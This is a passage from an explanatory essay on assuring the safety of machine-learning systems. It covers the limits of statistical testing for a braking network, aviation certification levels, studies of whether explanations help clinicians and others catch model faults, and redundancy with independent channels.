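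Even then, a disagreement may not be a failure, because the tree may be wrong or the network may brake a tenth of a second later without harm. Consecutive inputs are also very similar, so 11 disagreements could all come from one difficult second. The two models can also agree and both be wrong if a faulty sensor gives them bad data. To estimate a failure rate from the disagreement rate, the engineers would need to know how often a disagreement leads to an accident, which they rarely know.

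Choosing where to draw samples can make better use of them. If 1% of inputs involve a nearby obstacle, a general sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 such inputs, and the bound on disagreements among them is about 3%. Drawing all 10,000 from situations with a nearby obstacle reduces that bound to 0.03%. Dangerous disagreements of this kind would then occur on at most about 3 in a million of all inputs.

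Testing cannot establish the billion-hour target for conventional software either, because by the same rule it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation standards therefore don't assign a failure rate to software. They require more thorough development and verification as the consequences of failure get worse, and reserve failure-rate calculations mainly for hardware. A proof about a network would be evidence that a certain design error is absent, and would not supply a probability for those calculations.

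At level C, by contrast, the target for the whole function is about one failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would collect in about five weeks. SAE International and EUROCAE justify their draft's limit at level C by the novelty of the technology, but the number of flight hours required is another reason for a standard based on measured performance to stop there.

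### Explanations as evidence in healthcare

In medicine, engineers often cannot write the formula. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli, 2022) studies a system that advises when an intensive care patient can come off a mechanical ventilator. No short rule defines when a patient is ready, so the paper applies explanation methods to the model and builds the results into a safety argument to show which claims the explanations can support.

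A doctor can check whether the most influential features make medical sense. If the model relied heavily on a patient's record number, its accuracy on test data would not be reassuring. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient on their own. A plausible list of features does not show that the model combines them correctly, and it does not cover patients whose explanations nobody read.

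This kind of evidence works only if people notice faults when they see an explanation, and experiments give reason to doubt that they do. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from descriptions of their cases. Without help, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without help, and the small improvement could have been due to chance.

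Those explanations were highlighted images, which are harder to check than a rule. But people can also miss mistakes in a readable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. People who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output when it used few features. They were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

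Formulas are also hard to check by eye. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether a set of logical constraints would keep an agent safe and let it win a simple game. On average, they judged 45% of the specifications correctly. They tended to accept specifications even when they were faulty, and those who knew formal methods were often overconfident. This matters for the third step of the braking argument, because the solver takes the formula as given.

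Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, found that students answered questions about a model more accurately and quickly with a decision table than with a tree or rules. Larger models were harder to understand in every form. But the students were working out what a model would do, and a person can do that without noticing that the model is wrong.

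None of these experiments tested whether engineers could find a fault in a controller by reading a tree. A simple test would be to plant a known fault, give one group a tree and another only the simulator, and count how many people in each group find the fault within an hour. For now, the main evidence that trees help comes from individual cases, such as the agent that had learned to follow the wall, where the people who found the fault had also designed the method.

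### Whether assurance needs explanation

Guo and colleagues argue that people should be able to inspect the reasoning of a high-stakes system, and that an approximate explanation is legally insufficient. The AI Act is less strict, since it requires output that users can interpret but not an exact account of the computation. Guo and colleagues' argument is stronger when the test data contain the same flaw as the model, as with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study.

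The opposing view is that regulators should judge a system by how it performs and what happens when it fails. The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Notice* (2025) comes close to this for British military aircraft. It calls for clear performance targets, and the developer must show, with confidence that matches the risk, that the system meets them. It also includes the risks from AI in the ordinary safety case for the whole system. A developer could do much of this without explaining any of the system's decisions.

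Monitoring in service can add to the tests. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA expected an AI system for detecting other aircraft to reach certification as early as the start of 2026, supported by continuous safety assessment in use. Monitoring reveals frequent, minor faults well, but it would reveal a fault that destroys the aircraft only after the aircraft is lost.

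Redundancy deals with such faults by adding a second channel. The braking vehicle could have a short conventional program that reads a separate radar and brakes whenever the distance is 2.5*v* + 2 metres or less. Reviewers could then verify that program thoroughly and worry less about why the network produces a given output. The network would still be useful if, for instance, it braked earlier and more gently.

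This works only if the two channels rarely fail together. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If only 1% of the failures have a common cause, such as snow covering both sensors, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

Explanations can help find these common causes. If they show that two networks both recognise a stop sign by its red paint, engineers know that both could miss a faded sign. But the braking vehicle does not strictly need explanations, because engineers can specify when it must brake and build an independent program to apply the brakes. Nobody can write a short program that determines when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator, so the doctor has to act as the second channel. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough,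 and the clinicians who followed the biased model's predictions illustrate why.
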